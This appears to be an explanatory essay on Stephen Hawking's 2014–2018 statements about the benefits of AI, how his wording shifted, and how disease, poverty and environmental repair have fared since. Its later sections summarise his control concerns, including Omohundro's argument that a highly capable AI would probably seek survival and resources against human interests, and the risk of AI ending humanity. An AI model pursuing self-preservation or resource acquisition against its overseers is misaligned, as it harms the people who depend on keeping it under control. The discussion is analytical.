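# Stephen Hawking on the potential benefits of artificial intelligence

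## What Hawking said about the benefits of AI, 2014 to 2018

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a British theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge. His best-known result in physics is that black holes give off radiation, and his popular books made him one of the most famous scientists of his time. From 2014 until his death in March 2018, he also spoke repeatedly about artificial intelligence (AI). He held that powerful AI would turn out to be the best thing in human history or the worst, and that nobody yet knew which. The benefits he had in mind were mainly the end of disease and poverty, and later also the repair of some of the damage that industry has done to the natural world. He expressed these hopes in a handful of texts that share many sentences. Other people wrote or helped to write some of this material, so it matters when the words appeared and under whose name.

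AI was not Hawking's field. In the introduction to Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), the physicist Kip Thorne, a friend since 1965, divided its ten answers into six that rest on Hawking's science and four that "cannot possibly be rooted solidly" in it. The answer about AI is one of the four, though Thorne admired all of them. Hawking did use AI, however. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. According to the BBC's December 2014 report *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, the new speech system that Intel built for him, with help from the British company SwiftKey, involved a basic form of AI.

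When the BBC asked him about that system, Hawking said that the "primitive forms" of AI that already existed had "proved very useful", but that "full artificial intelligence" could end the human race, as AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) reported. Primitive AI here is the AI of his day, such as word prediction, and full AI is a machine that matches or surpasses human intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence, which goes well beyond full AI, as "intelligence far surpassing that of the brightest and most gifted human minds", a definition quoted in The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease* (2017). Hawking's sentences about benefits use none of these terms. They refer loosely to "AI" and its "tools", and to what people might do with their intelligence amplified by such tools.

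### The statements in order

Hawking's earliest statement from this period is an article prompted by *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about machine superintelligence that opened in April 2014. *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (Hawking 2014), published in the Huffington Post that month, argued that nobody should dismiss such machines as science fiction. Hawking wrote it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek of MIT. In May the Independent published a lightly edited version, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, again with Hawking as first author.

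Most of the article is about risk, and the benefits of AI take up one long sentence. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that had three of the four authors as advisers, announced the article in *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines* as a piece on "very plausible risks" and did not mention the benefits. The four wrote that the potential benefits are "huge" and that nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI tools magnify human intelligence, but "the eradication of war, disease, and poverty would be high on anyone's list". In public health, eradication means permanently reducing one disease to zero cases worldwide, but the four used the word more loosely, applying it to disease in general and to war and poverty.

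In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation concerned with threats to human survival, reused the sentence with a different ending in an open letter asking for research on how to make AI safe and useful. Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk both signed the letter, and both sat on the institute's scientific advisory board, as The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) noted. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories on 11 January. The Register reported more than 150 a day later, and the total eventually passed 11,000. The text of the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) follows the 2014 article closely up to the word "but". It then states that the eradication of disease and poverty "are not unfathomable", leaving out war, which the 2014 article had included.

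The next version, under Hawking's name alone, is the speech he gave on 19 October 2016 to open the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million joint project of Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. In the transcript, which the Centre published as Hawking (2016), in *LCFI Launch*, he again says that the potential benefits are "huge" and impossible to predict. He then makes a new point, that perhaps people will be able to use AI to "undo some of the damage done to the natural world" by industrialisation. He continues, "And surely we will aim to finally eradicate disease and poverty."

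Six months later he recorded a much longer speech for the GMIC technology conference in Beijing. The full text, in *霍金最新演讲* ("Hawking's latest speech") (Hawking, 2017), consists largely of material from the 2015 letter and the 2016 speech. Hawking mentions the environment twice, in nearly identical sentences. He also mentions disease and poverty twice, in different words. In one passage he says AI "has the potential to eradicate disease and poverty", provided that researchers make AI that people can control. In the other he says eradicating them is, "as I have said", not unfathomable. He leaves out the sentence about aiming to eradicate them.

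Hawking addressed the opening night of the Web Summit in Lisbon by video on 6 November 2017. The National's *AI could be 'worst event in the history of our civilisation'* quoted him as saying, "We will aim to finally eradicate disease and poverty." Ingham quoted the speech at greater length in *The Rise of Powerful AI*, and her quotations show that Hawking reused the whole passage on benefits from Cambridge a year earlier, leaving out only the word "surely".

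Hawking died four months later. *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out in October 2018, and its ninth chapter, "Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?", includes most of the earlier material. Hawking writes that "the eradication of disease and poverty is possible", where the open letter had said "not unfathomable". The chapter also repeats the Beijing line about AI's potential to eradicate both, and the hope of undoing environmental damage. Hawking adds a more modest and concrete benefit, saying that researchers are working on AI that, together with chip implants and wireless links between brain and body, would help people with spinal-cord injuries to move again.

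### What came off the list and what went on

| Statement | Text by | Disease and poverty | Other benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article, April and May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark, Wilczek | "high on anyone's list" | End of war; "great wealth" |
| Open letter, January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | "not unfathomable" | None named |
| Cambridge speech, October 2016 | Hawking | "surely we will aim to" | Repair of some damage to nature |
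| Beijing speech, April 2017 | Hawking, reusing the letter | "has the potential to"; "not unfathomable" | Repair of some damage to nature |
| Lisbon speech, November 2017 | Hawking, as quoted by The National | "We will aim to" | Repair of some damage to nature |
| Book, October 2018 | Hawking, completed by others | "is possible"; "has the potential to" | Repair of some damage to nature; "prosperity and equality"; help with paralysis |

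War is the only item that disappears for good. The reason is unknown. The institute wanted signatures from a broad range of AI researchers, and an end to war may have seemed harder to get them to endorse because it depends so much on politics. Hawking probably had not come to think war was unsolvable. When asked after the Beijing speech what might wipe out humanity from within, he named overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and lack of water, and said these were "all solvable", though he did not say that AI would solve them.

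Hawking, by contrast, did not mention the environmental benefit in 2014 or 2015, but he included it in the Cambridge speech and in every text after that. He also worded it more cautiously than the other benefits, qualifying it with "perhaps" and referring to only "some of the damage".

The book also makes a smaller, less noticed change to the 2014 article. In the article, Hawking and his co-authors wrote that AI may bring "both great wealth and great dislocation", a view they took from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. The matching sentence in the book describes AI automating jobs "to bring both great prosperity and equality". This version drops the dislocation and, for the first time, presents equality as a benefit of AI. Yet Hawking had warned of "great disruption to our economy" in all three speeches he gave between the article and the book. Because it is unclear who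 changed the sentence, the book's version is weak evidence of his own view.

### Aims, possibilities and forecasts

Hawking's statements differ more in their verbs than in the benefits they list. In 2016 he stated a goal, "We will aim to eradicate disease", without giving the odds of reaching it. His "surely" applies to "aim", so he was confident only that people would try. The subject "we" also means that people would do the eradicating, with AI as their instrument. The 2014 wording is weaker still, because a place "high on anyone's list" shows only that people want something.

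The phrases "is possible", "has the potential to" and "not unfathomable" imply that ending disease and poverty is possible, but they don't specify whether the chance is one per cent or ninety. "Not unfathomable" barely implies even that, since people can imagine many things that cannot happen.

Hawking did not claim in any of the six texts that AI will end disease, or even that it probably will. He did predict that AI would bring great change. He told the Cambridge audience that "every aspect of our lives will be transformed" and that AI's achievements so far "will surely pale" beside those of the coming decades. These predictions are about the size of the change, and they are as consistent with the worst outcome as with the best.

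Much of this got lost in summary. The press release for the Cambridge speech, the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, opens with the statement that AI "has the power to eradicate poverty and disease", and attributes it to the speech. The transcript, with "we will aim to", is further down the same page. After Lisbon, Detrick (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*, told readers of Fortune that AI, according to Hawking, "could also eradicate disease, end poverty" and undo the harm to the planet. There "we" has become "AI", the aim has become a capability, and "perhaps" and "some" have dropped out. The Reuters report was more careful in its text, where technology can "hopefully" undo some of the harm and "help end" disease and poverty, but VOA's *Stephen Hawking Says Technology Could End Poverty But Urges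 Caution* (2017) ran it under a blunter headline. The Next Web went all the way to a forecast in its headline, above an article that quotes the sentence about aiming. (It credits that sentence to an interview in Wired, though the passage matches the Cambridge speech of the year before.)

The journalists' summary, "AI could eradicate disease", is a poor account of what Hawking said in Lisbon but a tolerable one of his earlier speech in Beijing, where he spoke of AI's "potential to eradicate". The open letter does not contain that phrase, but press coverage of the letter in January 2015 used almost exactly those words. Whoever prepared the Beijing speech seems to have taken the phrase from a newspaper's paraphrase, and it went from the speech into the book.

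### Whose words these are

Hawking presented only the three speeches as his work alone. The 2014 article has four authors, with no indication of who wrote which sentence. Hawking acknowledged in Beijing that the institute drafted the open letter. Thousands of people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis. Hawking's signature shows that he agreed with the letter's general message, but the phrase "not unfathomable" is not good evidence of any one signatory's considered estimate of the chances.

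The book is a harder case because it is in the first person throughout. According to the publisher's note, it draws on Hawking's archive of speeches, interviews and essays, and his colleagues, family and estate completed it after he died. The AI chapter mixes whole sentences from the four-author article with sentences beginning "I think" and "I believe", and does not mention Russell, Tegmark or Wilczek. Small differences in wording show that the chapter follows the Huffington Post version of the article. Both say that dismissing intelligent machines would be "our worst mistake ever", while the Independent has "our worst mistake in history".

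None of this is a reason to doubt that Hawking held the view. He repeated it to audiences in Cambridge, Beijing and Lisbon, and in Beijing he presented the institute's phrase as his own with the words "as I have said". The shared authorship does limit what readers can infer from the details. The change from "not unfathomable" in 2015 to "is possible" in 2018 may not show growing confidence, because the institute's drafters chose the first phrase, Hawking was still using it eleven months before he died, and an editor may have introduced the second to remove a double negative. The six texts contain roughly two original passages, one from 2014 and one from 2016, and a good deal of copying, so they do not show that he thought the matter through on six separate occasions.

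Some of the benefits on the list are also more Hawking's own than others. The end of war appears once, in an article with three other authors, and he never repeated it when speaking for himself. The repair of the natural world first appears in one of his own speeches, and he kept it in every later one. Disease and poverty first appear in the shared texts, and he then included them in all three speeches.

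## Why Hawking expected large benefits, and how the three he named have fared

Hawking gave reasons for his hopes, though he gave them briefly. Hawking set them out most fully in the Cambridge speech and repeated most of them in Beijing. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Everything that civilisation has achieved is a product of human intelligence.
2. There is no deep difference between what a brain can achieve and what a computer can achieve.
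3. So computers can, in theory, match human intelligence and exceed it.
4. AI will amplify human minds, with benefits that are huge but impossible to predict.

Hawking's hope for benefits does not have to rest on his claims about computers matching brains. Amplified intelligence, meaning human minds made more capable by AI tools, requires only that the tools be useful. A calculator helps an accountant whether or not a machine could do the accountant's whole job. Full AI, however, does depend on computers being able to achieve what brains can.

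Hawking usually described the benefits of AI as amplifying human abilities. In Beijing he told a questioner that technology would soon be "supporting and advising us" in healthcare, work, education and science. Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018) quotes a similar line from his last book, that AI "can augment our existing intelligence", along with the science writer Michael Brooks's complaint that such remarks are "curiously prosaic". They are prosaic, but that makes them easier to defend, because even someone who doubts that machines will ever think can accept them.

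### Can a computer match a brain?

Hawking's evidence on this point was thin. Answering questions after the Beijing speech, he said that computers winning at chess and Go showed "no essential difference between the human brain and a computer". He added that his colleague Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, disagreed. Penrose holds that human understanding, especially in mathematics, involves something no computer program can reproduce. Victories at board games don't refute him, because a machine can win at Go without understanding anything in Penrose's sense.

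The dispute about understanding matters less for the benefits than it seems to, because Hawking's premise was about what computers can *achieve*. A drug, for example, works equally well whether or not its designer understood it. AI has also gone far beyond board games since 2017.

The logic also has a small gap. If a computer can achieve whatever a brain can, then computers can match people, but not necessarily exceed them. The 2014 article had filled this gap with the point that no law of physics stops matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. Hawking left that step out of both speeches, and in Beijing he followed the word "exceed" with "But we don't know."

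Hawking's description of the benefits as "huge" has to rest on his premise about civilisation. If intelligence produced everything people value, then more of it should produce a great deal more. Most of the serious disagreement is about that inference. His claim that nobody can predict the benefits doesn't support "huge", since unpredictable benefits might be small.

### The tool Hawking used

Hawking had personal experience of technology amplifying his abilities. By 2014 he could control little more than a muscle in his cheek. According to Scientific American's *Intel Upgrades Stephen Hawking's Portal to the World*, a cursor moved continuously across the text on his screen, and he stopped it by twitching his cheek, which an infrared sensor on his glasses detected as a change in light. He built words one character at a time, and his rate had fallen to about one word a minute as his disease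 advanced.

In December 2014, Intel unveiled a system that kept Hawking's cheek sensor but replaced the software. A word predictor from SwiftKey learned from his writing and suggested likely next characters and words, so he could accept a whole word instead of spelling it. Intel (2014) reported that he typed less than 20 per cent of the characters, that his typing speed had doubled, and that common tasks such as browsing and editing documents had improved tenfold.

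These are the manufacturer's figures, and they don't all measure AI. The tenfold gain came largely from ordinary software design. Intel's engineers spent years watching how Hawking worked, then added menus that cut some tasks from as many as 15 steps to five or fewer. Prediction meant Hawking had to type only 20 per cent of the characters, but his typing speed only doubled, probably because his old software already did some prediction and because reading and choosing suggestions takes time. If he started at one word a minute, he ended up at about two.

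The predictor made it easier for Hawking to express his thoughts, though it did not make him any cleverer. His cheek movements still limited how fast he could communicate. "Medicine has not been able to cure me, so I rely on technology," he said at the launch.

Reading brain signals directly was an alternative to using cheek movements. According to the study guide SuperSummary, Hawking's book predicted that people will connect their brains to computers through electrodes on the head or through implants. But Scientific American reports that he did not want a new system for himself, which ruled out both electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of brain activity through the scalp, and new kinds of eye tracking. Intel later released his software for free, and according to Intel's *Assistive Context-Aware Toolkit (ACAT)*, version 3.0 accepts input from a relatively cheap EEG kit.

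A brain implant has since allowed much faster communication than Hawking's system did. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, described a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of Hawking's disease, who had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech. When he tried to speak, software turned the signals into speech sounds and then used language models to find the most likely words. He communicated at roughly 30 words a minute, some fifteen times Hawking's probable rate, with about 97 per cent of the words correct. However, this result comes from one patient, and he needed brain surgery. He relied on AI far more than Hawking did, because he could not have used the signals to communicate without the decoding software.

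### Is intelligence what is missing?

Everything civilisation has achieved required intelligence, but it also required labour, materials, money, time and cooperation. Hawking's premise therefore makes intelligence necessary for progress, but does not show that adding more will speed progress up.

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the most detailed attempt to answer this objection. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has an interest in the answer. He asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are, meaning how much extra intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He concedes that five things can hold intelligence back: the speed of the physical world, missing data, the inherent complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of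 physics.

Amodei nevertheless expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. He argues that about one major discovery a year, typically a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that talent limits the rate of these discoveries. His main example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about the underlying bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AI systems could pursue them in parallel. He thinks a tenfold speed-up is plausible and a hundredfold one much less so, because some experiments have to follow others and cells take time to grow.

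Amodei bases these numbers on full AI. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and says he does not mean a tool for analysing data. Hawking's modest premise that tools amplify people therefore doesn't support benefits on this scale. He would need the more contested claim that computers can match and exceed human minds.

Clinical trials are the hardest case for Amodei. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any effect. Very effective drugs get through faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines did in nine months. He later speculated in an interview that trials might eventually take a year. Ruxandra Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he has confused a trial's chance of success with the time it takes to run.

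She uses osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, to show that picking better drugs is not enough. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7 per cent of its final-stage (phase III) trials succeed, against about 58 per cent across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years. That costs $500 million to $1 billion, which deters investors.

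This is strong evidence because it comes close to isolating the variable in dispute, but it doesn't fully refute Amodei's point. A drug that prevented nearly all fractures could be tested on far fewer patients than one that prevented half of them, but researchers would still have to wait for fractures to happen in the comparison group. Teslo proposes letting trials measure an early biological marker, such as bone density, instead of the eventual outcome. AI could help find such markers, but the effort to get bone density accepted took 12 years, and she blames most of the delay on scattered data, weak funding and slow regulation.

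The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the objection to the whole economy. In a September 2025 guide to their thesis, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that benefits arrive when people deploy AI rather than when developers build it. A capability has to become a product, users have to learn the product, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step can only happen so fast, however capable the model is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects the effects to take decades. He compares AI with the electrification of factories, where owners gained little until they had redesigned the buildings and the work around electric motors.

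Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, disputes the claims that AI spreads slowly and that there is little room above human ability. He argues that nothing about evolution on the savanna would have pushed human abilities to the highest possible level. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never took biology to be the limit, since people become more capable as their tools improve, including AI. This is almost exactly Hawking's idea of amplified intelligence, but they use it to support a forecast of slow, undramatic change.

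The two camps disagree about how quickly AI is being adopted, including how many doctors already use it. The guide cites a survey in which 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Alexander cited a figure of 76 per cent for doctors using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, but a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that the survey covered only doctors who already used such models. Both figures are now old, and neither measures whether patients got better.

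The Substack writer oliviahelens gives a sharper reply in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), accepting that the effects may be gradual at first but denying that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems logically right, because effects that start slowly can still speed up later, particularly if AI eventually takes over some of the work of adapting to it. But this doesn't show that they will speed up, and some of the delay is biological, as with osteoporosis.

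All this weakens Hawking's argument less than it weakens Amodei's timetable, because Hawking spoke of what "the coming decades" would bring and never promised results in five or ten years. But he did not discuss the other things progress needs, and the three benefits he named depend on them to very different degrees.

### Disease

Strictly speaking, people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox, whose last natural case occurred in 1977. In 2024, Amodei counted polio and guinea worm as nearly eradicated, at fewer than 100 cases a year. For most of what kills people in rich countries, the realistic goal is to prevent or cure it rather than to reach zero cases, because heart disease and most cancers don't spread from person to person.

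Amodei expects AI to make nearly all natural infectious diseases preventable or treatable and thinks it could cut cancer by 95 per cent or more, but he also expects some rare cancers to persist. He thinks that whether infections disappear worldwide depends as much on poverty and inequality as on biology. Even this very optimistic forecast falls short of Hawking's "eradicate disease", taken literally.

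Results are much more modest so far. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, published in 2026, notes that investors and companies put over $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024, but no drug labelled as AI-discovered had yet reached the market. Amodei conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises". Transformer attributes this mostly to a lack of suitable data. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, could learn from a huge, clean archive of structures that biologists had spent decades determining. No such archive exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases, and scientists can't watch a tumour cell evolve if measuring its contents kills it.

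One candidate, zasocitinib, is close to approval. It is a pill for psoriasis, a chronic inflammatory skin disease, and blocks an immune-signalling protein called TYK2. The American company Nimbus discovered it using software that combines physical simulation with machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on how broadly one defines the term. Takeda, which now owns zasocitinib, tested it against Sotyktu, a rival pill with the same target, and zasocitinib performed better, Gardner reported in June in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). The phase III evidence covers nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration is due to decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in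 Q1* (2026).

If the agency approves the drug, patients will have a better treatment, but the disease will still exist. Computing helped find the molecule, but Takeda still had to run large human trials, as other drug developers do. That fits *AI After Drug Development*, in which Abhishaike Mahajan, who works on AI for cancer therapies, does not regard finding candidates as the bottleneck. Still, a new drug often takes more than ten years to reach patients, so the shortage of approvals in 2026 is weak evidence about what the much stronger AI of the past two years will achieve.

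### Poverty

Success against poverty is easier to define. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, a line it raised in June 2025, and it estimated that about 800 million people were below that line that year. Ending extreme poverty would mean bringing that number close to zero and keeping it there. This would not end poverty in every sense, but it would still be an enormous change.

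Amodei is less confident about poverty than about disease, because economies depend heavily on institutions, and corruption and poverty reinforce each other. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 per cent a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of $2,000 a head, income would be about $5,000 after five years and would come close to China's level, at about $12,400, only after ten. At 10 per cent a year, the rate that the most successful East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century, the same increase would take 19 years.

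Those are targets and precedents, and Amodei gives no measurements showing that AI has reduced poverty anywhere. He also says AI could make poverty worse, because automation may deny poor countries the industrial jobs through which others grew rich. Growth in average income would not be enough if the poorest people got little of it, and Hawking himself made sharing machine-made wealth a condition.

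### The natural world

Hawking hoped AI would help "undo" environmental damage, which demands more than cutting emissions to slow it. It would mean taking carbon dioxide back out of the air or restoring lost habitats. Amodei expects AI to improve clean energy and carbon removal, and to make climate action cheap enough to weaken many of the objections to it, though he accepts that technology is not the only obstacle.

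AI also adds to the problem. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres had used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and that their consumption would more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. But it also estimated that wide use of existing AI applications, such as running factories, buildings and transport more efficiently, could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 per cent in 2035. That is several times what it expected data centres to emit.

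The comparison favours AI, but the electricity use is already happening, while the savings depend on thousands of firms and governments adopting the applications. The agency saw no momentum that would ensure they did. Cheaper energy services may also lead people to use more of them. Even a full 5 per cent cut would only slightly slow the rate at which carbon dioxide is added to the atmosphere.

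## How Hawking weighed the benefits against the dangers

In the December 2014 BBC interview, Hawking said that primitive AI was very useful but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". His reason was that full AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, while humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

On this account, the useful AI and the dangerous AI are different systems, so there is little to weigh. People could keep word prediction and choose not to build AI that matches humans. But the distinction is much less clear in Hawking's other texts. In the 2014 article, as The Independent printed it, the sentence about ending war, disease and poverty comes just before the statement that "success in creating AI" would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Primitive AI already existed,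 so "success" has to mean something far more capable. Hawking and his three co-authors expected the greatest benefits and the greatest danger from the same achievement.

The dangers also begin before full AI. The article lists economic upheaval and weapons that choose their own targets, and neither requires a machine cleverer than people. In Beijing, Hawking combined the two kinds of danger, giving "the ultimate use of powerful autonomous weapons" as an example of how full AI could end the human race. He also described a "virtuous cycle" in which even small improvements in AI are worth large sums of money, which attracts more investment in research. This implies, though Hawking didn't say so, that sales of useful AI help to pay for the development of dangerous AI.

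Because Hawking could not simply recommend taking the good AI and leaving the bad, he said the benefits would depend on two conditions: people would have to share the wealth that machines produce and keep the machines under control.

### Sharing the wealth

In October 2015, Hawking answered questions on Reddit, and Tegmark (2015) reprinted the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Asked about mass unemployment, Hawking replied that if machines produce everything people need, the outcome will depend on how it is distributed. Everyone could enjoy "a life of luxurious leisure" if the wealth is shared, or most people could end up "miserably poor" if the owners of the machines successfully lobby against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome, "with technology driving ever-increasing inequality". In a Guardian column in December 2016, quoted in the World Economic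 Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2016), he predicted that AI would extend the loss of factory jobs "deep into the middle classes".

One rough check on the trend is labour's share of income, the percentage of an economy's output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The rest goes to owners as profits, rent and interest. In the United States, labour's share was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). A different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 per cent in the same quarter. That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less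 than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

The trend has therefore continued in the direction Hawking feared, but these figures don't show that AI caused it. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November speech that the share began to fall in 2001, long before today's AI, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). He said the fall had been particularly steep over the past year, but that changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain part of the decline. He gave three possible explanations for the rest: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. He also said AI had caused "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's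 Barr* (2026). In July, he had noted some evidence that AI was making it harder for young people to enter certain occupations (Barr, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, 2026).

Workers' share of output can also fall without leaving them in misery. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, average hourly pay and benefits rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation over the year, while output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent. Workers on average gained a little, but less than if pay had kept up with output.

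Labour's share of income would be close to zero even in Hawking's good outcome, because people living in luxurious leisure don't earn wages. How well people lived would depend on who owned the machines and how much governments redistributed. The poorer half of American households hold only about 2 per cent of the country's wealth, EconoTimes reported, so they would get very little of any income that moved from wages to profits unless ownership spread or governments redistributed it.

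Some evidence, however, suggests that AI could narrow the gaps between workers. Barr describes an experiment in which professionals with college degrees wrote short reports and analyses, first alone and then with AI. The AI cut the time they took by 40 per cent and improved quality by 18 per cent, and the people who had done worst alone gained most. Hawking worried about the gap between workers and owners, which the experiment did not test.

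The book's AI chapter, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, has "equality" where the 2014 article had "great dislocation". This is hard to reconcile with what Hawking said on Reddit and in the Guardian about growing inequality. Unlike dislocation, equality is also out of place in a list of dangers, and in both versions the sentence comes between warnings about autonomous weapons and machines that nobody can control. The substitution looks more like careless editing than a change of mind, but its cause is unknown.

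### Keeping control

Hawking made control a condition of AI's benefits. In Beijing, he said in a single sentence that AI could eradicate disease and poverty and that "researchers must work to create AI that can be controlled".

His reason was that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," as he wrote on Reddit in the answers that Tegmark reprinted. A very capable AI will be very good at achieving its goals, so people are in trouble if those goals differ from theirs. He compared this to a person in charge of a hydroelectric green-energy project who has nothing against ants. If the area to be flooded contains an anthill, "too bad for the ants". Most people would call such a project beneficial, but pursuing its goal effectively while ignoring the ants' interests still harms them. An AI powerful enough to repair the natural world could harm people in the same way.

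A biologist on Reddit objected that living things compete because evolution selected them for it, and that an AI would have no such history. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could have any goals. But he cited an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it survives and has more resources. A very intelligent AI would therefore "probably" try to survive and gather resources whatever goals its designers gave it, and it might take those resources from people. The argument leaves open the possibility that designers could prevent this.

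In Beijing, Hawking said that the existing tools were inadequate, naming reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, and simple utility functions, which score outcomes by a fixed formula. He called for research to find a robust solution to the control problem. Researchers still had no such solution in late 2026. Developers' methods for aligning and monitoring their models were imperfect, and the models were far more capable than those of 2017.

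Solving the control problem would not guarantee that AI's benefits are shared, because an AI that does "what we want" might serve only its owners. According to Ingham, Hawking warned in Lisbon that AI could bring "new ways for the few to oppress the many". Reliable control could make that danger worse, because the machines would obey those few.

### Is there nothing between best and worst?

Hawking never gave probabilities for the best and worst outcomes, but he varied how firmly he claimed that AI would be one or the other. In 2014 he and his co-authors wrote that humanity was facing "potentially" the best or worst thing in its history. On Reddit he said AI was "likely" to be one or the other. In Beijing and Lisbon he said it "will be either", and in the book he applied the claim specifically to superintelligent AI.

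Taken literally, "will be either" rules out every outcome in between, a strong claim for which Hawking gave no argument. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slow and undramatic change, which is much closer to the middle. When Barr set out best and worst cases for AI's effect on inequality, he added that there could be "many scenarios in between". Hawking's own two conditions allow some of them. People might keep AI under control but share its products badly, so that it cured diseases for those who could pay while leaving many others poorer.

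Hawking sometimes mentioned a third possibility. In both Beijing and Lisbon he said that people cannot know whether AI will help them "infinitely", ignore and sideline them, or destroy them. Being ignored might not keep people safe for long. If Omohundro is right, an AI with no interest in people could still take things they need, just as the engineer floods the anthill without thinking about the ants. People would be safe only if the AI's goals required little, or if something stopped it from taking more.

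"Best or worst" is easier to defend as a claim about the stakes, meaning that the possible outcomes range from extremely good to extremely bad and nobody knows which will occur. Hawking could argue for research on that basis alone.

### Why he wanted research rather than a halt

On Reddit, Hawking went directly from "best or worst" to the conclusion that "there's huge value in getting it right". He didn't explain his reasoning, but simple arithmetic shows why he could conclude this without knowing the odds.

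Suppose the best outcome has value B, the worst has value W, and the chance of the best is p. The expected value of building powerful AI is then pB + (1 − p)W. If research raises the chance of the best outcome by a small amount d, the expected value rises by d(B − W). This gain doesn't depend on p, so an extra percentage point is worth the same whether the chance of success starts at 10 or 90 per cent, and it is worth a great deal if the best and worst outcomes are very far apart. This assumes that the research works and doesn't also speed up the arrival of AI that nobody can yet control.

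Whether to halt depends on the odds. Let S be the value of a world without powerful AI, B and W the values of the best and worst outcomes, and p the probability of the best. Going ahead is better than halting only if p is greater than (S − W)/(B − W). If the potential gain and loss relative to S are equal, p has to be above 50 per cent, and if the loss is nine times the gain, above 90 per cent. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the end of disease and poverty is good would need to be very confident of success, and Hawking said that nobody knew which outcome was coming. On its own, then, "best or worst" supports a halt at least as well as it supports more research.

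Hawking seems to have thought that progress in AI could not be stopped. "We are not going to stop making progress, or reverse it," he said in January 2016 at the recording of his BBC Reith Lectures, so people have to recognise the dangers and control them. CBS News' *Stephen Hawking* shows that he was talking about science and technology in general, with nuclear war, global warming and engineered viruses as the examples. But he took a similar view of AI in late 2017, when he told Wired that "the genie is out of the bottle" (Galeon, 2017). If nobody can stop AI, people can only try to make a good outcome more likely. The claim that nobody can stop it is about politics and human behaviour, and Hawking asserted it without much argument.

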